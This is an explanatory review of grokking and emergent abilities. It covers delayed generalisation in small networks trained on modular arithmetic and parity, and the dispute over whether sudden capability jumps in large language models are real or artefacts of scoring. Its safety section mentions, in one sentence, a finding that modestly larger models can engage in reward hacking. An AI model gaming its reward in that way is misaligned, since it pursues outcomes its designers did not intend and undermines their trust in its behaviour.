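# Sharp and gradual transitions from memorisation to generalisation in neural networks, and how far their onset can be predicted

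## What is a transition from memorisation to generalisation, and what would make it sharp?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step to bring the network's outputs closer to the known answers for a set of examples. A network that gets every training example right may have memorised them, meaning that it fitted them in a way that doesn't carry over to any other examples of the same task. Or it may have generalised, meaning that what it computes also gives correct answers on examples outside the training set. Networks sometimes memorise first and generalise later, and the change can look very sudden. Whether it is sudden depends on what one measures, what one varies and how one defines "sudden".

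### The vocabulary of training, on one small task

Addition modulo 113 is ordinary addition that wraps round at 113, so 100 plus 20 gives 120 − 113 = 7. Each of the two inputs runs from 0 to 112, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (a tiny version of the architecture behind large language models) on 30% of these pairs, about 3,800, and held out the remaining 8,900 or so as a test set. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it has to learn any relation between numbers, such as 58 coming after 57, from the examples.

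For each pair, the network outputs a probability for each of the 113 possible answers. The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer. It is zero when the network is certain of the correct answer and about 4.7 when it gives every answer the same probability. Training loss, the quantity that training minimises, is the average loss over the training pairs. Test accuracy is the share of held-out pairs for which the correct answer gets the highest probability. Random guessing would score a little under 1%.

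Nanda and colleagues also used weight decay, which in their set-up shrinks every weight by a thousandth of its value at each step. A weight that did nothing to lower the loss would therefore halve roughly every 700 steps. They trained for 40,000 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training pairs, which in their set-up is also one update of the weights. They repeated the run with five seeds, the random numbers that fix a run's initial weights and data order, so the same settings produce a different network with each seed. A checkpoint is a copy of a network saved part-way through training, which lets researchers later take measurements they hadn't planned.

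In all five runs the networks first memorised the training data, so training accuracy quickly reached 100% while test accuracy stayed low. After around 10,000 epochs, test accuracy rose to nearly 100% because a circuit that performs the addition had formed.

### The experiment that named grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described this delay and named it grokking, after a verb Robert Heinlein coined for deep understanding. They trained a two-layer transformer with width 128, four attention heads and about 400,000 non-embedding parameters. Its tasks were tables of binary operations: addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, several polynomials modulo 97, and the composition of permutations of five objects. The network trained on a random part of each table and had to predict the remaining entries.

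Their best-known run used division modulo 97 with half of the table as training data. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy took close to a million to get there, and showed very little sign of generalisation before step 100,000. It is an extreme case and they chose it as one: they raised the training budget tenfold and switched weight decay off, to show how late generalisation can begin. Most of their other runs had weight decay and a budget of 100,000 steps. (Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok at all without weight decay or some other regulariser, so the role of weight decay evidently depends on the rest of the recipe.)

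The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network trains on. For the permutation task, Power and colleagues measured the median number of steps to 99% test accuracy over seven seeds. When the training set held between 25% and 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of data increased this median by 40 to 50%, which compounds to a factor of between five and eight over five points. The time needed to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Long delays were typical only near the smallest dataset from which the network generalised within the allowed number of steps. With more data, the training and test curves followed each other more closely. On one of the polynomials, x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalised, even with 95% of the table.

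Grokking therefore means that generalisation comes late. It need not also come suddenly, although the famous plots show both at once. When Nanda and colleagues gave their network enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both losses still fell sharply together some way into training.

### Training time, amount of data, model size

A transition can occur over the training of a single network, or across networks trained on datasets of different sizes, or across networks of different sizes. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, use "training curve" for a plot against training time and "learning curve" for a plot against the number of training examples, and they warn that much of the literature uses "learning curve" for both. Public discussion of sudden abilities in AI has mostly concerned model size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a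 theoretical treatment of deep learning, also treats training time as a separate axis along which abilities emerge, with grokking as the standard example.

A transition can be abrupt in training time but gradual in model size. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied the Pythia models, a public family of language models with saved checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters and with ten random seeds per size. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, the probability of the correct next number stayed very small within a single run and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The step at which it jumped varied widely between seeds, and some of the smaller models never made this jump. Averaged over seeds, however, onset moved gradually earlier as model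 size increased, and all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

Their measurement is limited by the spacing of the Pythia checkpoints, which are 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run. A rise that took 900 steps would look the same as one that took five.

The dataset size at which generalisation appears means little unless the number of training steps is also reported. In Power and colleagues' experiments, final accuracy stayed at 100% over a range of dataset sizes, but the time to reach it grew steeply as the dataset shrank. If every run stops at step 100,000, a plot of test accuracy against dataset size will therefore show a jump at the size where generalisation takes 100,000 steps. Longer training would move the jump to smaller datasets.

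### Four meanings of "sharp"

The weakest meaning of "sharp" is a jump in a threshold metric such as accuracy, which counts each answer as wholly right or wholly wrong. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) separates "grokking in accuracy" from "grokking in loss" because an answer counts as correct as soon as the right number has the largest output, but the loss keeps falling until all the probability is on that number.

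An accuracy threshold can by itself produce the appearance of grokking, even in a model simple enough to solve on paper. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar-Sinai (2023) trained one linear function to imitate another and counted an example as correct when its squared error fell below a fixed cut-off. Late in training, the test loss equals the training loss multiplied by a constant, 1/(1 − √λ)², where λ is the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. With nine dimensions for every ten examples, the constant is about 380. Both losses fall smoothly at the same exponential rate, so the training loss passes the cut-off first and the test loss passes it later. The accuracy plot therefore shows textbook grokking, although the model never switches from memorising to generalising.

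One can test whether a jump comes from the metric by scoring the same checkpoints with a continuous measure, such as the loss. If the jump disappears, it came from the metric. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments on modular addition, the test loss also drops suddenly, so the jump remains.

In a second sense, a change is sharp if it is narrow relative to the time at which it occurs. The choice of axis misleads many readers about this. Power and colleagues plotted their division run on a logarithmic time axis, where every tenfold increase takes up the same length. Test accuracy begins to rise around step 100,000 and nears its ceiling around step 1,000,000, which appears as one short stretch at the right-hand edge. On a linear axis the rise fills nine-tenths of the run, so the most famous picture of sudden generalisation shows a change that is slow in this sense. Logarithmic axes compress whatever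 happens late, though Viering and Loog recommend considering them for learning curves, where a linear axis can hide small but real gains.

The transition is narrower in other runs. Nanda and colleagues' test loss falls somewhere between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, so the drop takes up at most a third of the training time elapsed by its end. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network without attention on addition modulo 97, with very strong weight decay. They measured time relative to epoch 145, when average test accuracy rose fastest. All 30 of their runs reached 99% between epochs 170 and 182, about a sixth to a quarter later.

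Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, offer a way to put numbers on this. They fit the same S-shaped curve to training and test accuracy,

A(t) = a · erf(s(t − t*)) + b,

where t* is the time of the jump, s says how compressed the jump is, and erf is the error function, a standard S-shape. The relative grokking gap is the test jump time divided by the training jump time, minus one. Sharpness can be absolute (the steepest slope of the test curve) or relative (that slope divided by the steepest slope of the training curve). They tried this on the linear model just described and on a small network that had to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, with irrelevant random bits added to lengthen the delay. In both settings, and on both measures, later jumps were less sharp. Two toy settings are not much to generalise from, but the result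 does count against the habit of treating a long delay and a sudden rise as a single phenomenon. To establish sharpness in this sense one needs several measurements inside the rise, on a stated time axis, and a width reported next to the time of onset.

Physicists use "phase transition" in a stricter sense. Any change in a finite system is smooth, however steep it looks. In a phase transition, the change keeps narrowing as the system grows and approaches a true discontinuity or singularity at infinite size. If it stays smooth even in that limit, it is only a crossover. A steep curve at one size can't distinguish the two, so Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, set out to test for a phase transition across a range of sizes. They used the modulus as the system size, kept a two-layer transformer and its training settings constant, and varied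 the fraction of pairs in the training set. They ran 50 seeds for each combination of 13 prime moduli and ten fractions. For each trained network, they computed how far its internal activity on held-out pairs was concentrated in a few directions, a pattern that earlier work had linked to grokking.

The change in this quantity became steeper as the modulus grew. At a genuine transition, a ratio built from the quantity's variation across seeds should take the same value for every system size at one critical point. The curves of this ratio crossed near a training fraction of 0.39. A denser follow-up with moduli up to 397 put the crossing near 0.42 and narrowed the scatter of the crossings from 0.057 to 0.019. The peak of the variance across seeds also kept growing with the modulus, whereas at a crossover it would level off. These results are decent evidence for a transition in the physicist's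 sense, although they fitted only one alternative, a simple levelling-off curve. The evidence also concerns a change with the amount of data, not how fast test accuracy rises within a run. Chen and colleagues do apply the physics to training time, treating the epoch as an inverse temperature, but they intend all their thermodynamic terms as effective descriptions.

Bi and colleagues could not determine which type of transition they had observed. In a first-order transition, like the freezing of water, two states coexist at the boundary, so runs that differ only in their random seed should split into two groups there. One of their statistics suggested a first-order transition at the largest moduli, but the runs did not split in this way.

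The fourth thing people mean by sharp is that results are bimodal, with some seeds clearly succeeding, others clearly failing and few in between. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports this for small transformers and for partly retrained language models, with the odds of success shifting gradually as models grow. Establishing it requires training dozens of seeds or more under identical settings, scoring them on a continuous measure, and testing whether a distribution with a single peak could explain the scores. The result also depends on when training stops. If every run jumps quickly but at a random moment, as in the Pythia models, a mid-training snapshot will contain one cluster that has jumped and one that has not, and more training might merge them. Chen and colleagues' 30 runs all made the change within 12 epochs of one another, which shows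 that a change can be fairly narrow in time without a lasting split between seeds.

### Why it matters for safety

Developers test checkpoints from part-way through training, and smaller models of the same family, to predict how the model they plan to release will behave. These predictions are reliable to the extent that behaviour changes gradually between the models tested and the one released. Nanda and colleagues motivate their work with a 2022 finding by Pan and colleagues that increasing a model's parameter count by as little as 30% can lead to reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in ways its designers did not intend. AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that the field has no concise predictive theory of capability jumps, and that training runs with the same architecture can end in qualitatively different solutions,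 some memorising and some generalising. It argues for forecasting and steering training, because an evaluation of the final checkpoint comes after the money has been spent and perhaps after harm has been done.

Some kinds of sharpness make a test less informative than others. A jump that comes from a threshold metric is the least serious, because a continuous score would already have shown movement at the earlier checkpoint. To track a change that happens quickly, tests have to be run at intervals shorter than the change itself. If transitions sharpen as systems grow, experiments on small systems will understate how abrupt the transitions are in large ones. Where outcomes split across seeds, a clean result from one run is weak evidence about the next, even at the same size and on the same data.

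## What changes inside a small network when it groks?

The network trained on addition modulo 113 generalised suddenly, but the change inside it had begun about 8,000 epochs earlier and was much more gradual. Nanda and colleagues could track this change because they had first worked out how the trained network adds.

### How the network adds

The network places the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle, like hours on a clock face, and adds by rotating. It does this at five frequencies at once. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113, so counting from 0 to 112 goes round the circle k times. In the network studied most closely, the five key frequencies were k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

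The calculation has three steps. The embedding, a table that turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) at each key frequency. These values are waves, rising and falling as the input runs from 0 to 112. The attention layer and the layer of neurons after it then multiply the waves of the two inputs together and combine the products using two identities from school trigonometry:

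cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

This gives the angle of the sum. Since the circle closes after 113 steps, the wrapping round takes care of itself. Finally, the output layer gives every candidate answer c a score, called a logit, using one more identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

It adds these scores over the five frequencies. A function called the softmax then turns the 113 totals into probabilities.

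For 100 + 20, the correct answer is c = 7, so a + b − c is 113, which is a whole number of turns at every frequency. All five cosines equal 1, and their total is 5. With only the frequency k = 14, the wrong answer 15 would score 0.998, barely less than the correct answer. The other four cosines add only about 0.4 for 15, giving it a total of about 1.4 if all five frequencies count equally.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful. In 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation. This is unusually strong evidence about what a neural network computes, although it comes from a one-layer network and a task with a neat mathematical solution.

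### Three phases behind one jump

After identifying the key frequencies, they computed two new measures across training. Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything except the key frequencies (and a constant) from the network's output, which shows how well the addition circuit would do alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies, which shows how well the network can still answer those pairs without the circuit. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so deleting five of them hardly affects a network that has only memorised.

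| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | low and flat | high and flat | rises | begins to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

The rise in excluded loss shows that, during circuit formation, the network was coming to depend on the waves for answers it had previously memorised. The training and test curves gave no sign of this change. Test loss stayed high, presumably because the memorising part of the network was still making a useless contribution to the scores of unseen pairs. In the cleanup phase, weight decay removed the memorising part, since the circuit could produce the training answers with smaller weights, and most of the jump in test performance came from this removal.

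Calling the change "gradual" needs some qualification, because the restricted loss curve bends where test loss starts to drop and keeps falling throughout the cleanup. The circuit was still improving while test performance jumped, which is slightly at odds with Nanda and colleagues' statement that it formed well before grokking. Nobody could have computed either measure at epoch 5,000 of a first run, because both use the five frequencies found in the finished network. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that, for such measures, researchers usually analyse the final mechanism and then apply what they learned to earlier checkpoints.

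### Progress when there is nothing to memorise

A long plateau can also hide progress in a network that has no opportunity to memorise. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of small network on sparse parity, a task where the input is a string of n random bits and the answer depends on whether the number of ones among k particular bits is odd or even. The network has to discover which k bits matter. With 50 bits, three of them relevant, there are 19,600 possible triples, and a guess with only two of the three right does no better than a coin toss. The main experiments used fresh strings at every training step, so the networks could not overfit. For almost all of the architectures, the error still stayed near chance for a long time and then fell rapidly.

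The run times are evidence that training does not find the right bits by random search. Random search sometimes succeeds in the first few steps, but Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes in a million trials. Runs that started from the same initial weights also took similar times, even when they were trained on different data.

Barak and colleagues' mathematical analysis shows that the gradient, which determines how training changes each weight, contains a faint signal from the start. Its average over all possible strings differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits. For a single neuron whose weights all start equal, the difference is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), and roughly n^(k−1) examples are enough to detect it. Training keeps amplifying this signal. They observed this by tracking the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which grew during the plateau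 and distinguished a network learning parity from one trained on noise.

A simplified network that they solved exactly shows how steady amplification produces an abrupt curve. It divides the bits into k groups, with one relevant bit in each, takes a weighted sum of every group and multiplies the sums together. The weight on each relevant bit grows at a rate equal to the product of the relevant weights in the other groups. With three groups and all weights starting at 1, each relevant weight w obeys

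dw/dt = w², which gives w(t) = 1/(1 − t),

and the irrelevant weights stay at 1. Suppose each group has 100 bits. At t = 0.5 the relevant weight has doubled to 2, but the other 99 bits still drown it out and the network is right 50.2% of the time. At t = 0.9 the weight is 10 and accuracy is about 66%. At t = 0.99 it is 100, more than the other 99 bits can outvote together, and every answer is correct. Barak and colleagues prove that for three or more groups, the share of training time spent with an error of at least 49% approaches 100% as the groups get larger.

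When they instead reused a small fixed set of examples, with weight decay, the networks grokked, overfitting first and generalising later. Slow amplification and memorisation can evidently occur together, but the parity plateau can occur without memorisation.

### From fixed features to learned ones

One influential explanation for why a network first fits its training data in an unhelpful way is that it can do so without changing its features much. Features are the intermediate quantities that a network computes from its input, such as the waves in the addition network, and they are more or less random at the start of training. A network with enough weights can fit its training set through small adjustments that mainly change how the output combines these random features. Researchers call this lazy training, and the network then behaves like a linear model with a fixed set of inputs. In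 rich training, the features themselves change.

Kumar and colleagues explain grokking as a shift from lazy to rich training. The network fits the training examples early, using features that suit the task badly, and test performance improves only once it has learned better ones. They argue that the delay depends on how fast the features change and how well the initial ones match the task. Lyu and colleagues (2023) proved a related result, which Gning and Dohmatob (2026) summarise in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*. If the initial weights are large and weight decay is small, training first tends towards the solution that fixed features would give, and much later towards one with the smallest possible weights or the widest margin between right and wrong answers.

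The parity results lend some support to the lazy-to-rich account. Barak and colleagues show that no fixed set of features of moderate size can handle every sparse parity, so the narrow networks that solved the task must have learned new features. But this doesn't establish that a lazy phase caused the delay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) points out that the account also leaves unclear why typical grokking tasks induce lazy training at all, and why weight decay is often needed to escape it in deeper networks or in networks trained on the log-probability loss.

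### Delay without a new algorithm

The linear models in *Grokking in Linear Estimators* grok although they have no features to learn and no algorithm to discover. The accuracy threshold accounts for the jump, but not for why the test loss lags behind the training loss in the first place. The model learns each direction in its input space at a speed proportional to ν, the amount by which the training inputs vary in that direction. With learning rate η, the two losses are approximately

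training loss = average of ν·e^(−4ηνt)

test loss = average of e^(−4ηνt)

where both averages run over all directions. When there are barely more examples than input dimensions, the training inputs hardly vary at all in some directions. The model learns these very slowly, and the factor ν keeps its mistakes there almost invisible in the training loss. New inputs vary equally in every direction, so the test loss counts the mistakes in full.

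The delay between the two accuracy curves comes out at about

log(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²),

where λ is again the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. Going from λ = 0.5 to λ = 0.9 makes the delay almost eighty times longer. Above λ = 1 the training data leave some directions out entirely, and without weight decay the test loss never reaches zero.

*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) also reports grokking in linear models and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting functions without a neural network. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) describes a solvable model that groks without weight decay, sudden spikes in the loss or rounding errors, all of which other researchers have proposed as causes. A late rise in test accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model has come to "understand" anything. The evidence that the addition network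 learned a new algorithm comes from the deletion experiments, and it would hold even if there had been no delay.

Gning and Dohmatob's own model is only slightly more complicated than a linear one, and it separates three events that a learning curve does not distinguish. Each example has a label, +1 or −1. One "core" input equals the label multiplied by a small number ε, so its sign always gives the label, but the signal is weak. The remaining d inputs are noise. The model multiplies the core input by a product of two weights and adds a weighted sum of the noise inputs. When the two weights start small, the model is slow to learn the core. With n training examples and d slightly below n, it can quickly fit most of the training labels using chance correlations in the noise. It learns the core on a much longer timescale, about 1/(2ε(1 − d/n)).

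Even then, test accuracy may still be low. In this model it equals Φ(θ/‖w‖), where θ is the part of the label that the core supplies, which rises from near 0 at the start to 1, ‖w‖ is the size of the weights on the noise inputs, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Gning and Dohmatob ran experiments with 400 examples and 395 noise inputs. At that ratio, their formulas imply a test accuracy of about 54% when the model has learned half of the core. The model has to learn about 94% of the core to reach 95% test accuracy. With 360 noise inputs, learning 83% of the core is enough to reach the same accuracy.

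This looks a lot like the cleanup phase in the addition network, with the useful part largely in place and leftovers from the early fit still spoiling the answers. But the cause is different. In the toy model, the noise weights shrink because the core gradually takes over their role, even without weight decay. Too much weight decay can even prevent generalisation by limiting the core's growth. With 360 noise inputs and ε = 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 kept the model below 95% permanently. The model is also given its core feature and only has to amplify it, so it leaves out feature discovery, which is the hard part of learning parity and probably modular addition.

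### When the arithmetic gives out

Rounding is involved in some effects that researchers had attributed to learning itself. Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower its training loss further just by scaling up all its logits by the same factor. Suppose the correct answer's logit is 10 higher than that of each of 112 wrong answers. The loss is then about 0.005, and doubling all the logits cuts it to about 0.0000002 without changing any prediction. Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimisation, and they found that once the network had fitted the training data, the gradient pointed largely in this direction.

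The growth of the logits eventually causes a numerical error in the softmax. The probability of the correct answer is 1/(1 + s), where s is the combined weight of the wrong answers relative to the correct one, and s shrinks as the logits grow. In the usual 32-bit format, adding anything below about 0.0000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. The computed loss then becomes zero, the gradient for the correct answer vanishes and useful learning stops. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

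They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. With enough training data, test accuracy rose until the collapse set in. Calculating the softmax in 64 bits delayed the collapse and let test accuracy rise further. When the network was trained on only 40% of the pairs, the collapse came before test accuracy improved at all, so the network appeared unable to grok without weight decay. But when they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly, the same network grokked on the same 40% without weight decay, and its weight norm rose substantially as it did.

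The collapse explains why generalisation sometimes never arrives. Prieto and colleagues attribute the delay itself to the scaling that precedes the collapse, because updates that mainly enlarge the logits make little other progress. To test this, they built an optimiser that removes the scaling direction from each update, and the network then generalised quickly, without the initial period of overfitting. The input encoding also mattered. When they represented each number by a random string of 14 bits instead of a separate symbol, training and test accuracy rose together. The long delay therefore depends on the combination of task, encoding and training method, not on modular addition alone.

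*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) tests the role of rounding more cleanly. It keeps the softmax but changes how the computer evaluates it, in a way that would make no difference in exact arithmetic. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, the corrected version still grokked, and did so sooner than the standard version on all five seeds. Its final test accuracy averaged 100%, against 94% for the standard version. On a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, the standard version reached 61% test accuracy, then hit the rounding limit and fell to 23%, while the corrected version reached 85%.

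The correction also removed "slingshots", sudden spikes in training loss that often coincide with jumps in test accuracy and that some researchers had suggested as the mechanism of grokking. Adam, the standard optimiser, divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. While rounding keeps the gradients at zero, that average shrinks. When a few gradients become nonzero again, Adam divides them by a tiny number and takes a very large step. Barron and colleagues note that in some networks without weight decay these steps can help by accident, because they enlarge the weights and so reduce the effective learning rate. But in their modular addition runs with weight decay, the spikes only slowed grokking. Nanda and colleagues had used 64-bit arithmetic to avoid such problems, so rounding is an unlikely source of their three phases.

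### Why later jumps are softer

If different mechanisms can produce the delay, they may also produce jumps of different shapes. In both the linear model and the small parity network that Miller and colleagues studied, later jumps were less sharp. They lengthened the delay in the linear model by bringing the number of input dimensions closer to the number of examples, and in the parity network by adding irrelevant bits, a method that *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* calls concealment. They fitted the declines in sharpness with straight lines on logarithmic scales, which is equivalent to fitting a power law.

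For the linear model, the chain rule explains most of this softening. The slope of the accuracy curve is the slope of the loss curve multiplied by the sensitivity of accuracy to loss. That sensitivity is about the same whenever a loss curve crosses the fixed threshold, for both training and test data. Because the loss falls more slowly as training continues, accuracy rises more slowly when the crossing comes later.

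Their explanation for the parity network is more speculative. Training has to find a solution that is simple as well as fitting the data, and they assume that the pressure towards simplicity works more slowly. With few irrelevant bits, the network finds the general solution while it is still fitting the data, and accuracy rises quickly. With many, it fits the data first, and then only the slower pressure moves it towards the general solution. This explanation can't apply to the linear model, which had no such pressure. It does suggest that stronger weight decay would sharpen a late jump in the parity network, but they varied only the number of irrelevant bits, so their results can't be used to test this.

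## When an ability appears suddenly in larger models, is the jump real?

The jumps in small networks happen while a single network trains, whereas the better-known jumps in language models appear when researchers compare finished models of different sizes. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether the jumps in language models are real or an effect of how the models are scored.

### Abilities that small models lack

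In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Their examples came from models now several generations old. The score of OpenAI's GPT-3 on a test of simple arithmetic stayed close to zero until the model reached 13 billion parameters, then rose sharply. Google's LaMDA showed the same pattern at 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² arithmetic operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did substantially better.

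A smaller model's failure can wrongly suggest that its approach will not work at larger scale. Even at its full 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. Its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was at fault, and suggested a different design. But Google's PaLM later beat guessing at 540 billion parameters without such a redesign.

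An ability doesn't appear at a fixed model size. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests, PaLM did better than random guessing with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 and LaMDA did not with more than twice as many. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in architecture may explain this.

The plots also have few points. The GPT-3 family has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and the PaLM family has none between 62 and 540 billion. With gaps that large, a gradual rise over most of a tenfold increase in size looks the same as a sudden jump.

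### How exact match turns a slope into a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that threshold metrics produce most of these jumps. Language models write their answers in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. Exact match, a common threshold metric, gives credit only if every token of the answer is right. If an answer has n tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability pⁿ. For an answer of ten tokens:

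| Accuracy on each token | Exact-match score |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Per-token accuracy rises by less than 20 percentage points, but under exact-match scoring the answers go from mostly wrong to mostly right. *Brain in a Vat* (2023), a critical review of language models, adds that widely spaced model sizes make the jump look even more sudden.

Real scores can follow this pattern. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) quotes results on three-digit addition from an earlier study by Ganguli and colleagues: 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The score rises by about 6 points per doubling of model size in the first interval and 19 in the second, so progress seems to accelerate. If every answer has three digits, all equally hard, and errors are independent,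 the same scores imply per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. By this rough calculation, per-digit accuracy rose by 19 points per doubling in the first interval and 13 in the second, so progress slowed slightly in the interval where the ability seemed to emerge.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in several ways, which Berti and colleagues describe. They rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with token edit distance, which counts how many tokens of an answer would have to change to make it correct, and the sharp curves became much smoother. They also generated more test questions, because a short test can't distinguish a very low score from zero. If an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability 0.5, it gets about one answer in a thousand completely right, so it will usually score zero on a 200-question test. With enough questions, the smaller GPT-3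 models scored above chance. Schaeffer and colleagues also made abilities appear to emerge suddenly in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable metric.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that scoring by exact match could make steady improvement look like emergence. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved among small models whose scores were still flat. But they considered the choice of metric an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer in which errors could compound. They also could not tell from the loss at what size the scores would start to rise.

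### What the smoother curves prove

Berti and colleagues think the mirage argument is overstated. They point out that edit distance is an odd measure of arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also object that the plots with more test questions use a logarithmic scale for accuracy, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. The objection to edit distance seems weaker to me than the one about the scale, since the mirage argument requires only that some relevant quantity improves steadily and that the score can be calculated from it.

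The dispute is partly about what "emergent" should mean. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains that Schaeffer and colleagues allow threshold metrics, but argue that if people call an ability emergent because it was unpredictable, the label no longer fits once a continuous score makes it predictable. Exact match is still the right measure for someone who needs all ten tokens to be correct, and the rise from 0.11 to 0.90 is a real change in what the model can do for them. They can use the continuous score to anticipate that change.

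Schaeffer and colleagues also searched BIG-Bench for jumps and found none on most of its metrics. They counted a jump only if the difference between the best and worst scores was more than 100 times the typical difference between neighbouring model sizes. Berti and colleagues consider this far too strict and suggest that ratios between 20 and 100 could also count. Their own example of an obvious jump, four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, has a ratio of only 8.5, which is below both thresholds. The ratio is therefore a poor way to detect jumps when there are so few models.

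*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues, though sceptical of sudden jumps, allowed for some genuine discontinuities. Zhao and colleagues cite the Schaeffer group's figure that 8% of the BIG-Bench datasets with the strongest apparent jumps remained emergent.

### A threshold that continuous scores leave in place

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. Pretraining loss is a language model's average error in predicting the next token during pretraining, the long first stage of training on a huge body of text. The team trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same pretraining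 loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

On eight benchmarks, including tests of trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily from the beginning. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. On these, all three models stayed at chance until the pretraining loss had fallen to about 2.2. Another 28 models, none with more than 6 billion parameters or 500 billion training tokens, stayed close to chance on all four.

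Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and it started to improve at the same threshold. They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but they argue that this early improvement had nothing to do with answering the questions. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5 on average, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model uses the question, so only a score below 0.75 is evidence of ability, and none of the models tested scored that low before the threshold.

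They make a similar objection to work by Xia and colleagues, who found that models' loss on the correct option fell smoothly on almost all of BIG-Bench. The loss on the wrong options was falling too, and the two losses diverged only late in training. A model can learn that an answer should look like one of the options long before it can tell which option is right. So a smooth curve is evidence against a jump in an ability only if the quantity plotted is part of that ability.

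However, a threshold need not involve a jump. After the loss passed 2.2, scores climbed gradually. Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. In their formula, performance above chance is zero until the loss L falls below a threshold η, and then grows as L keeps falling. For a fixed amount of training data, they use the standard scaling law

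L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that no model can avoid, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. The ability then appears at

N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

A curve that only bends at this size satisfies the formula as well as one that jumps. These results are good evidence that extrapolating test scores can fail, since the flat part of a curve doesn't show where it will bend, but they are weaker evidence that the change is sharp.

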